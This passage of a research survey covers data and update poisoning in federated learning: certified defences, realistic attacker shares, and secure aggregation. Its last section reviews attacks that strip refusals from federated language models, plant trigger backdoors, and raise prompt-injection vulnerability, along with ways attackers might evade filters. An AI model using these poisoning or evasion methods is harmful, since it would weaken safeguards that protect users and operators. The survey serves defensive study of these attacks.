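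In a federation, the same definition can apply to participants instead of examples. The server limits the length of each update and adds noise to the sum. Since the server does this itself, malicious participants can't avoid it, and the proof covers update poisoning too. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) cites work from 2023 that studied such guarantees in federated learning. Hiding one participant among millions takes little noise, but hiding one of 40 takes a lot, and the noise lowers accuracy.

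Abstract Gradient Training leaves the training procedure mostly as it is and calculates where the weights could end up. In its simplest form, it keeps an interval for each weight and widens it at every step to cover anything the attacker might do. For example, if a weight is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and a batch of five examples has gradients of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0, honest training moves the weight to 0.99. If the attacker can replace one example and the training software clips every gradient to between −1 and 1, the highest possible average gradient is 0.32, from replacing −0.1 with 1, and the lowest is −0.16, from replacing 0.3 with −1. The new weight must therefore lie between 0.968 and 1.016.

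The next step starts from that interval instead of a single number, so every gradient becomes an interval too. After the last step, the operator checks whether the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. If it is, no allowed poison could have changed the prediction.

Training with this calculation usually takes less than twice as long, but the intervals grow quickly with more layers, wider layers or longer training. One reason is that the method assumes the worst case for every weight simultaneously, although no single poisoned example could cause all of those worst cases together. The method also assumes that the initial weights and the order of the data are fixed.

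The experiments therefore used small models. For a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons that predicted household electricity use, the error bounds remained informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all the training data. On MNIST, Sosnin and colleagues reduced each image to 32 numbers and let the attacker change only the labels. They got certificates within seconds, but partition-and-vote gave stronger ones in every case they tested. On a set of retinal scans, they fine-tuned only the last layer of a small network, in batches of 6,000 images. Altering about 500 images per batch (8%) by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel was enough to bring the network's certified accuracy below its accuracy before fine-tuning. If the attacker changed only labels, this took about 600 images (10%).

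Exact calculations show how much the intervals overstate the danger. In a small test with 128 training points, ten weights and one false label, the intervals had a combined width of 339.7, compared with 15.3 for the exact limits, which an optimisation program computed. The intervals took two seconds to compute and the exact limits took 54 minutes. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the attack, the training and the final test into one optimisation problem. Its solution gives both the worst possible attack and the exact guarantee. They solved it for single-layer models with 80 to 320 training points. On one data set of 100 points, the program could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when there were at most five false labels. Interval-style methods gave a certified accuracy of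 0% in the same experiments, so the exact method is currently the only informative one at that scale. It is still far from handling even MobileNetV2.

A participant in a federation can also watch the model and adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, proved a limit for attackers who see the current weights θ before choosing each poisoned example z. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm that the attacker wants to maximise and θ′ the weights after the next step. For any function V of the weights, the long-run average harm is at most

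$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\; \Big(\mathbb{E}\left[V(\theta')\right] + \ell(\theta) - V(\theta)\Big)$$

When we sum the bracket over many steps, the V terms cancel because each step subtracts what the previous one added. This leaves only the harm, whose average can't exceed the bracket's largest value. The defender looks for a function V that makes this value small. Bose and colleagues calculated useful limits for estimating an average and for linear classifiers, and left other models to future work.

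### Covering the test input as well

A saboteur who removes robustness during training does so to prepare for a later evasion attack. The proofs above mostly cover unaltered test images, and an ordinary robustness certificate covers only the model that training happened to produce. Together, they don't guarantee protection against sabotage during training followed by evasion. In Mehra and colleagues' attack, for example, the poisoned models still had valid certificates, but for much smaller changes to the image.

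A joint certificate has to prove that the answer is the same for every allowed combination of altered training set and altered test image. RAB, a method from 2023, does this by adding random noise to both and averaging the predictions of many models. Rose and Oprea extended the approach in October 2026. Their attacker can alter up to m of the n training examples, each by at most $\varepsilon_f$, and the test image by at most $\varepsilon_{te}$, with separate limits for labels. The defence has four steps:

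1. Draw k training examples at random, with replacement.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of them and to the test image.
3. Train a model on the noisy examples and let it classify the noisy test image.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the most common answer.

The proof asks how different these random inputs could look with and without the attack. If the attack hardly changes their distribution, it can hardly change the votes, whatever the training does in between. A draw that contains s altered examples differs from its honest counterpart by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon_f^2 s + \varepsilon_{te}^2}$ in ℓ2 length. In the simplest version, the share of votes for any class can then change by at most

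$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr[s]\left(2\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_f^2 s+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right)$$

where s follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n. Suppose that 1% of the examples are altered, k is 100, and σ is twice as large as both $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_{te}$. Then τ is 0.15 if the attacker alters only the training data, 0.20 if it alters only the test image, and 0.27 if it alters both. The leading class can lose 0.27 and the runner-up can gain 0.27, so the answer is safe if the lead is more than 0.54. A vote of 80% to 20% would pass. Rose and Oprea use finer measures of difference that certify more.

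Random draws made a large difference in their experiments. On a two-class version of MNIST (ones and sevens), with changes of up to 1 in ℓ2 length to both training and test images, they certified over 45% of test images when 2% of the training data were altered. RAB, which keeps all the altered examples, could not certify any test images once more than 0.5% of the training data were altered. Still, 45% is low for telling ones from sevens, and reaching it took 10,000 models. On data with more than two classes, adding noise to labels did more harm than good.

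Abstract Gradient Training can also include the altered input in its final check. On the retinal scans, however, certified accuracy fell below 50% with a test-time change of 0.009 per pixel, even without poisoning. The usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) is more than three times as large.

Applying these proofs to a federation raises two problems. First, their guarantees depend on how many training examples an attacker controls, and one participant among 40 with equal shares controls 2.5%, more than the 2% in the MNIST test. Second, someone has to draw examples at random from everyone's data and add the noise, which conflicts with keeping the data private. If the participants did this themselves, a malicious one could skip both steps and send any update.

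### A vote among participants

Partition-and-vote suits a federation better, because the data are already partitioned by participant. Every participant would train its own model, and the server would collect the models without averaging them. A malicious participant would then control one vote, whether it poisons its data or its weights.

Suppose 40 honest participants would vote 30 to 10 that a picture shows a cat rather than a dog. Each participant who turns malicious can move one vote from "cat" to "dog". If nine do so, "cat" still wins 21 to 19, but ten produce a tie. The vote therefore tolerates up to nine malicious participants.

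An evasion attack can flip honest votes too. If t of the models that vote "cat" have no certificate for this picture, the proof has to assume that an attacker can flip all of them with one altered image. The condition becomes

$$r < \frac{a-b}{2} - t$$

| "Cat" votes without a certificate | Worst honest vote under evasion | Corrupted participants tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 to 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 to 13 | 6 |
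| 6 | 24 to 16 | 3 |
| 9 | 21 to 19 | 0 |

Each vote that an attacker can flip at test time means the guarantee can tolerate one fewer corrupted participant. The calculation counts all ten other votes as "dog" from the start, because the attacker might also switch any votes for a third class, such as "horse", to "dog".

The certificates for the individual models limit what the vote can guarantee. In Zizzo and colleagues' experiments, the zonotope method certified 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 1/255 but none at 8/255. With no certificates, t would be 30 and the vote would guarantee nothing. Running PGD on each model would estimate t without proving it.

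Each participant would also have only about 1,250 CIFAR-10 images, too few to adversarially train a good model. Eight groups of five could instead each train a model by federated averaging on about 6,250 images. But one malicious participant can replace its whole group's model, so the guarantee now depends on the number of corrupted groups. A 7-to-1 vote tolerates two corrupted groups, or one if an attacker can also flip a single vote at test time. In the worst case, every malicious participant is in a different group, so the federation tolerates two of 40 participants (5%) instead of nine (22.5%). Ordinary federated averaging amounts to having a single group, so one malicious participant can decide the only vote.

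## How small a minority would suffice in a real deployment?

Under plain averaging, one malicious participant can be enough in a federation of any size, if the server picks it at the right moment and accepts its update. If the server clips or filters updates, the attackers' share of the participants matters much more. Experiments so far have used shares from 2% to 47%, usually in federations of a few dozen participants. Whether anyone could reach such a share in practice depends on who the participants are and how they join.

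### The objection that real attackers are rarer

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that research on poisoning assumes far too many attackers. Studies of leading attacks assumed that up to 25% of participants were malicious, and studies of defences assumed up to 50%. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, consider at most 0.1% realistic for data poisoning and 0.01% for update poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among experts, not on counts of compromised phones.

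Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones. At an estimated $25 per phone, buying that many would cost about $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could instead use it to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud.

They tested attacks that aim to lower clean accuracy. The table gives the results in per cent for plain averaging, which they say was the only rule that production systems used. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and Purchase contains shopping records.

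| Data set | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% malicious | Update poisoning, 0.01% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

With clipping, MultiKrum or trimmed mean, the loss was mostly below one point even when 1% of participants were malicious. Clipping protected about as well as the other two rules, which need more computation. That difference matters in production, where a round can include 5,000 participants, too many to compare every pair of updates as Krum does.

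The results for update poisoning under plain averaging are less reassuring than they look. By default, the CIFAR-10 and Purchase federations had 1,000 and 5,000 participants, and 0.01% of either is less than one participant, so it is unclear what the figures for those two datasets represent. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a loss of ten points in its introduction but about two in its results section.

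The figures also record the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. With 50 participants per round and 0.01% of the pool malicious, a malicious participant is selected in about one round in 200. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that this participant then stops all further learning, but by that time the model has learned a good deal. An operator who keeps the most accurate version therefore loses little. But unhardening can leave clean accuracy unchanged or raise it, so the same operator might keep the sabotaged version.

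Over the 500 rounds of the FEMNIST experiment, the server has a 92% chance of picking a malicious participant at least once. But the attacker can't choose the round, and the effect of a replacement made well before the end of training may wear off.

The objection is stronger for servers that clip updates. In the earlier single-weight illustration with clipping, attackers who make up a share s of the participants can hold the weight about 20s below its robust value of 1, so a share of 0.01% lowers it by 0.002 and a share of 1% lowers it by 0.2. Attackers need a 4% share to hold it at the non-robust value of 0.2. The constants are arbitrary, but the example shows why a very small group achieves little when each member's influence is limited.

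### Cheap fake participants

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service keeps out fake accounts. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) accept this for Gboard and Apple's Siri, but consider large numbers of fakes plausible in less well-guarded systems, since a single computer can emulate many phones. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that only one in 100 has the right app and real data, so control of a genuine participant costs $100.

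In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server drew 25 participants per round from a pool of 1,000 or slightly more and combined their updates using the median. The table shows what attackers achieved with 20% of the pool.

| Genuine participants taken over | Fake participants | Cost | Clean accuracy after the attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.61 |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.49 |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.29 |
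| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.78 |

In the two mixed attacks, the attacker trained an image generator on the genuine participants' images and used its output to compute harmful updates. This did almost as much damage as taking over 200 real participants, at a small fraction of the cost.

This attack only had to break the model, but unhardening has to leave it able to classify ordinary images well. Fake participants give the attacker more weight in the average but no new data. The five genuine participants had ten aeroplane pictures between them. In the 2023 unhardening experiments, the colluders had thousands of images, and the model still lost 11 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Suitable public data would help the attacker.

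Some later papers have adapted to the objection. *BadSampler* (2024) presents a poisoning attack designed for the conditions that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies evasion attacks instead. In these attacks, a single participant needs only its own copy of the model to make altered inputs that also fool other participants' models, so sabotaging the training is worthwhile only if the federation has already become robust.

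### How random sampling can give attackers a round

A robust aggregation rule works on the updates from one round, and attackers may make up a larger share of that round's participants than of the whole pool. In the certificate experiments by Zizzo and colleagues, for example, attackers with 35% of the pool waited until they held three of the five places in a round, which gave them control of the median. Attackers in that position don't need to scale up their updates, and they can behave honestly until such a round comes, leaving no earlier misconduct for the server to detect.

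If attackers make up a share p of a large pool, the probability that they hold at least three of five places is

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{5-k}$$

If attackers make up 35% of participants, they have a 23.5% chance of holding a majority in a given round, or almost one in four. At 5%, the chance is only 0.12% per round, but over 1,000 rounds they have a 69% chance of controlling at least one. The next table extends the calculation to rounds of 50 participants, where a majority is at least 26. All figures are percentages.

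| Attackers' share of the pool | Rounds controlled (5 drawn) | Chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds (5 drawn) | Rounds controlled (50 drawn) | Chance of at least one in 1,000 rounds (50 drawn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 23.5 | over 99.9 | 1.0 | over 99.9 |
| 20 | 5.8 | over 99.9 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 69 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
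| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Sampling therefore helps attackers mainly when the server draws very few participants. If it draws 50 per round, a 5% share of attackers is no longer enough. At the 0.1% share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, attackers would almost never control even a round of five.

The calculation assumes that every participant is equally likely to take part. Phones often join only when idle, charging and connected to Wi-Fi, but an attacker can keep its devices ready all the time. If honest phones are available a tenth of the time, attackers with 1% of the pool make up about 9% of the available devices. With five devices drawn per round, they would almost certainly control at least one of 1,000 rounds.

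### Federations of a few institutions

Federations of organisations ("cross-silo", as opposed to "cross-device" federations of phones) have between two and about 100 participants. One malicious hospital among ten is 10% of the participants, and one among 40 is 2.5%, the same share as the single attacker in Kim and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 test. With fewer than five participants, Krum can't guarantee protection against even one attacker.

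If updates are weighted by number of examples, a hospital with 40% of the examples can replace the shared model by multiplying its update by only 2.5, in whichever round it chooses.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue here from motive and access instead of numbers. The participants have signed contracts, and professionals maintain their software. Several institutions would have to risk a breach of contract together, or one would have to hack the others and risk prosecution. An attacker would also have to stay inside an institution's systems for a long time, which is harder than stealing data once.

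Unhardening weakens the last of these points, because under plain averaging one round near the end of training is enough. The contracts may well deter most participants, but Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves give competing banks as an example of participants who don't trust each other.

Data poisoning is easier to arrange, since an institution's customers or patients can supply false data without breaking into its systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 institutions with malicious users either spread evenly or concentrated in a few. Mislabelled data had no effect on clean accuracy, even with plain averaging. They didn't test poisons with correct labels, such as the stability attack, or measure robust accuracy. Still, the centralised experiments also found little general damage when attackers altered a fifth of the data or less.

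### What secure aggregation hides

The usual defences against malicious updates require the server to examine each update. Secure aggregation prevents this because an update can reveal private training data. In a common version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose three participants have the values 1, 1 and −1 for some weight. The secret number is 7 for the first and second participants, −3 for the first and third, and 4 for the second and third. They send 1 + 7 − 3 = 5, 1 − 7 + 4 = −2, and −1 + 3 − 4 = −2. The server adds these up and gets 1, the correct sum, but can't tell who had the −1. (Real protocols use large numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so each masked value looks completely random.)

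The server therefore can't shorten long updates itself. It could ask participants to shorten their own, but a malicious participant can ignore the request. Cryptographic proofs can enforce a length limit without revealing the update, but they require more computation.

The server can still test the combined model and discard a round in which robustness has collapsed. But doing so also discards the honest participants' work and doesn't identify the attacker, who can try again when next selected.

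Servers can also use secure aggregation within small groups and take the median of the group averages. With 40 participants in eight groups of five, the median withstands three corrupted groups. In the worst case, every attacker is in a different group, so the federation tolerates only three (7.5%), instead of the 19 it could tolerate if the server took the median of individual updates. Larger groups give more privacy but reduce the number of attackers the federation can tolerate.

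### Honest participants who skip adversarial training

Adversarial training takes three to ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Federated Robustness Propagation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2021). It can also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2024), federated adversarial training on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 1.20% to 20.24% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.06% to 43.28%. A participant who has a slow phone, or who isn't concerned about evasion attacks, therefore has good reasons to skip adversarial training.

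Hong and colleagues measured how much robustness a federation loses when many participants do so. They divided digit images from five sources among 50 participants and used a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for plain averaging and for their method, FedRBN.

| Who trains adversarially | Plain averaging | FedRBN |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | about 58 | 62.0 |
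| 20%, with digits from several sources | about 43 | 55.8 |
| 20%, all with MNIST digits | about 38 | 58.5 |

Under plain averaging, robust accuracy fell by about 15 points when four-fifths of the participants stopped adversarial training, while clean accuracy changed by less than two points. A few saboteurs who only skip adversarial training should therefore do little harm, because they barely change the share of participants who do it. To do serious damage, they have to scale up their updates, coordinate with others or time their attack well.

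Honest participants who skip adversarial training make a saboteur harder to detect, because their updates move the model in the same direction as the saboteur's. A strict filter such as the median may also discard the updates of the few participants who do train adversarially.

FedRBN shares robustness through batch normalisation, a type of network layer that rescales values using their mean and variance. Altered images produce different means and variances from unaltered ones, so the method keeps a separate set for each. Participants who lack the computing power for adversarial training have no set for altered images, so the server estimates one by averaging the sets of those who do the training. It gives more weight to participants whose statistics for unaltered images are similar to the recipient's. The recipients then also train on their unaltered images with the estimated statistics,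 which doubles their computation but still takes much less than PGD.

This may give saboteurs a new way to attack. At the default setting, a participant whose similarity score is 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times as much weight. A malicious participant who claims to train adversarially, and whose ordinary statistics closely resemble a victim's, could supply nearly all of the victim's statistics for altered images. Hong and colleagues say their method can be combined with robust aggregation, but the aggregation rule would have to cover these statistics too.

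Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* that robust accuracy can fall late in training because adversarial examples make the participants' data differ more. To counter this, their method, SFAT, gives participants unequal weights. An extension, SFAT*, is meant for groups where only some participants train adversarially, and it combines their updates in a hierarchy. If the server relies on participants to say which kind of training they did, a saboteur can lie.

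*When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* (2026) reports that a single participant doing adversarial training can make CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models about as robust as when every participant does it. That would save much computation, but it would also make that participant an obvious target for an attacker.

*TrajSyn* (2025) moves adversarial training to the server, which runs it on synthetic images derived from the participants' successive updates. Participants can no longer skip this training, although malicious updates could still distort the synthetic images. If the server needs each participant's updates separately, the method would also conflict with secure aggregation.

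### Whether it has happened

None of the studies discussed here documents a real case of participants removing a shared model's robustness. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because an operator could easily miss the loss of robustness or attribute it to an innocent cause.

Attackers may also have had few targets. The production systems named by Shejwalkar and colleagues predict the next word in Gboard, recognise speech for Siri and assess credit risk at WeBank, a Chinese bank. The researchers don't say that any of these systems uses adversarial training, without which a model has little robustness to remove.

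## Does the same happen to language models trained to refuse?

Malicious participants can do something similar to language models. In experiments from 2024 and 2026, attackers who made up 20% to 50% of a small federation removed most of a model's refusals of harmful requests, while the model stayed about as useful on ordinary ones. But these experiments used plain harmful requests, so their results, unlike robust accuracy, don't measure resistance to deliberate attacks at test time.

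### What corresponds to clean and robust accuracy

The usual test-time attack on a model trained to refuse is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the refusal. Robust accuracy corresponds to the share of harmful requests that the model still refuses under jailbreak prompts, and clean accuracy corresponds to its usefulness on ordinary tasks. Researchers often measure usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of questions whose answers another language model grades from 1 to 10.

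The comparison is loose because text has no natural perturbation budget. A jailbreak can be any text of any length that preserves the harmful request, so a measured refusal rate applies only to the prompts tested.

A complete loss of refusal is also easier to notice than a loss of robustness in an image classifier. The server can check for it by sending the model a few hundred harmful requests, without running an attack. The closest counterpart to unhardening would be a model that still refuses plain requests but is easier to jailbreak.

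### Removing refusals during joint fine-tuning

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studied a federation that trains a language model on example requests and answers. Three of its ten participants were malicious and trained on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They didn't scale up their updates. The server drew three participants per round for 100 rounds.

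The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe. The honest participants trained on one of two collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat. The attackers' data came from an existing public collection or a language model.

| Honest data | Attack data | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, best of six aggregation rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
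| LMSYS-Chat | Public | 66.15 | 25.96 | 27.88 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 66.15 | 11.35 | 16.73 |
| WildChat | Public | 43.27 | 12.31 | 14.04 |
| WildChat | Generated | 43.27 | 5.78 | 10.19 |

The attack reduced safety by between 61% and 87% of its original value. Usefulness hardly changed with LMSYS-Chat, where the MT-Bench score stayed at 4.19 or fell to 4.14. With WildChat, the score fell from 4.75 to 4.54 or 4.40. The attack worked about as well with 50 and 100 participants when 30% of them were malicious.

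The choice of honest data also mattered, since the unattacked model was 23 points less safe with WildChat than with LMSYS-Chat. All these models started from the pretrained Llama2-7B, which had no safety training. The attackers were therefore mostly preventing the model from learning to refuse, whereas unhardening removes resistance that the model already has.

Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, repeated the attack on the newer Llama3.1-8B with different shares of malicious participants. With LMSYS-Chat and public attack data, the safety score fell from 75.77% to 20.77% when two of the ten participants were malicious, and to 7.69% when five were. The MT-Bench score rose slightly. Most of the drop in safety had already occurred with two attackers, the fewest they tried, so the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough.

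Participants in these federations usually train and send only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to a frozen model. The model-replacement calculation applies to those matrices too, so under plain averaging a single attacker could in principle replace the shared adapter with one that removes refusals. None of these studies tested this.

### Can the server recognise the malicious updates?

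Robust aggregation did little against the attack by Ye and colleagues. Their abstract gives the largest improvement as 4 points, but their tables include larger ones, such as 5.4 points for Krum as measured by the judge model. No aggregation rule came close to restoring the model's original safety.

They suggest that the malicious updates are hard to spot because answering a harmful request in detail resembles answering an ordinary one. The experiment's design may also have contributed. When the server draws three of ten participants and three of the ten are malicious, attackers hold a majority in 18% of rounds. Three updates are also too few for Krum's guarantee to hold.

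In *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), all ten participants, up to four of them malicious, took part in every round. In a test with planted triggers, two existing filters, FLAME and FreqFed, caught 16% and 23% of malicious updates on average and rejected about half of the honest ones. *FedGraph* looks for updates that are too similar, because attackers with a common goal push the model in the same direction. It links updates whose directions nearly match, then excludes participants whose position in the resulting graph is unusual. This caught 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones. Attackers who knew about the filter could try to make their updates less alike.

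*Safe-FedLLM* instead trains a simple classifier in advance on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates. With 30% malicious participants, its best version raised safety from 14.81% to 77.12%, while the best of seven aggregation rules reached 20.58%. The classifier had learned from the same kinds of malicious data that the attackers later used, so the test doesn't show how it would handle other kinds. The classifier also has to be retrained for each base model.

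The best version has another weakness. Each participant trains a second adapter, which the server uses only for the check. A malicious participant could train this adapter honestly and still send a harmful main update. The attackers in the experiments changed only their data, so they didn't try this.

### Repair after training

Ye and colleagues also proposed a repair that doesn't require identifying the attackers. After joint training, the server fine-tunes the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples, which pair ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The table shows the percentage of safe answers for three sources of repair data.

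| Honest data | Attack data | Attacked | Existing data | Data from another model | Data from the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | Public | 25.96 | 44.23 | 84.23 | 72.88 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Generated | 11.35 | 34.32 | 83.08 | 72.69 |
| WildChat | Public | 12.31 | 17.50 | 82.12 | 57.69 |
| WildChat | Generated | 5.78 | 13.27 | 72.50 | 62.12 |

Repair data from either language model made the model safer than it would have been without an attack. The loss in usefulness varied, and was largest with LMSYS-Chat and public attack data when the model generated its own repair data. In that case, the repair lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.14 to 3.73, compared with 4.19 without an attack.

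This is a practical defence if the server is honest, because malicious participants can't interfere after training ends. It also works with secure aggregation, since the server needs only the combined model. But the safety test again used only plain requests, so it doesn't show how well the repaired model resists jailbreaks.

Cleaning the data before training is less useful against malicious participants. *FedDetox* (2026) is meant for participants who pass on toxic examples unknowingly. It filters the examples on participants' own devices, so a malicious participant could switch the filter off.

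### Hidden triggers and general loss of refusal

Most research on poisoned language models concerns backdoors that are activated by a trigger. An ordinary safety test can miss these because its prompts don't contain the trigger, but it will detect a general loss of refusal.

Chen and colleagues found that this distinction doesn't always hold for refusals. They tried to plant five triggers in Llama2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training. Under plain averaging, the model complied with 43% to 57% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, and with 40% to 47% of those that didn't. When the planted behaviour was an insult, it appeared in 44% to 92% of answers with the trigger and at most 3% without it. The researchers suggest that loss of refusal spreads because it is a general willingness to comply rather than one specific output.

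The attack may have failed the condition that ordinary performance stay normal. Under plain averaging, the attacked models had a reported perplexity of about 256,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and random guessing over the model's whole vocabulary would give a lower figure.

Triggers can also enter a federation without any malicious participant. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) scattered poisoned examples among honest participants who didn't know about them. When 2% of everyone's data was poisoned, the trigger worked more than 70% of the time. When one participant in ten had 10% poisoned data and the rest had none, it worked less than 1% of the time.

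Zhao and colleagues call existing defences fundamentally ineffective against this threat, but in their own tests Krum and FreqFed kept the trigger's success near zero as long as fewer than half of the participants had poisoned data. FreqFed failed in the tests by Chen and colleagues. It may have worked better here because Zhao and colleagues gave participants similar data, which makes honest updates easier to recognise as a group.

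### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples matter?

For triggers, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training data. In the largest experiment of its kind at the time, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a trigger that made them produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data.

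They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, but the training data included examples of such refusals, which taught it to refuse when the trigger was absent.

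Clean data may even strengthen a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 number lists from another model that had been instructed to answer in German. Each request for a list included the name Michael. The new model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, without the name or the German instruction, it answered 72% of requests from "Michael" in German. They suggest that the clean examples help the model link the behaviour to the name instead of the task. Honest participants' data might have the same effect in a federation, but the researchers didn't test this.

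Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive later safety training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested this with a different triggered behaviour and much more poison (0.1% of the pretraining data). After three stages of further training, 20% of cases still showed the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts.

A few poisoned examples can establish a trigger because clean data rarely contain it and so don't teach the model to ignore it. Refusal examples from honest participants directly oppose a general loss of refusal, so the share of harmful examples should matter more for that kind of attack. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), a score for harmful answers rose from 2.2 to 16.2 when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and to 57.3 at 30%, while accuracy on the ordinary task fell by only two points. But the dataset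 seems to have been fixed at 1,000 examples, so the number and share of harmful examples rose together.

Much smaller shares can also do harm. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became moderately more likely to give harmful answers, without any trigger. In tests of 24 open models, larger ones were generally more susceptible, although the Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend.

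By comparison, altering 20% of the training images barely affected the robustness of adversarially trained classifiers. The results probably differ because adversarial training teaches robustness in every batch, whereas the other 98% or more of the data used by Bowen and colleagues was text from books, which doesn't teach refusal. A federation whose honest participants provide few refusals might be similarly vulnerable.

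In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that general damage to a model's text prediction follows a power law in the share of corrupted pretraining data. This supports the idea that the share matters for damage that occurs without a trigger, but they didn't measure refusals.

### Weakening resistance to a test-time attack

The closest counterpart to lost robust accuracy is greater vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model is supposed to process. For example, a product review might contain an order to call the product bad, and a model summarising reviews might obey it. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, added 100 poisoned examples to 1,000 honest ones used to train a model's preferences. The success rate of a strong injection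 attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose by 33 percentage points on average.

The poison didn't depend on a fixed trigger, and it also made the model more vulnerable to other kinds of injection. Scores on standard capability tests changed little, so, as with unhardening, an operator would have to run the relevant attack to discover the damage.

Shao and colleagues trained the model centrally, but the poisoned examples could come from crowd workers or users who rate a chatbot's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that ratings alone can change a model's behaviour for all users. A few hundred examples can have measurable effects, even when most feedback is honest. In a federation of 11 participants with equal amounts of data, one participant could supply as large a share of poisoned examples as Shao and colleagues used. No one has tested whether the vulnerability would remain after that participant's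 update was averaged with ten honest ones.
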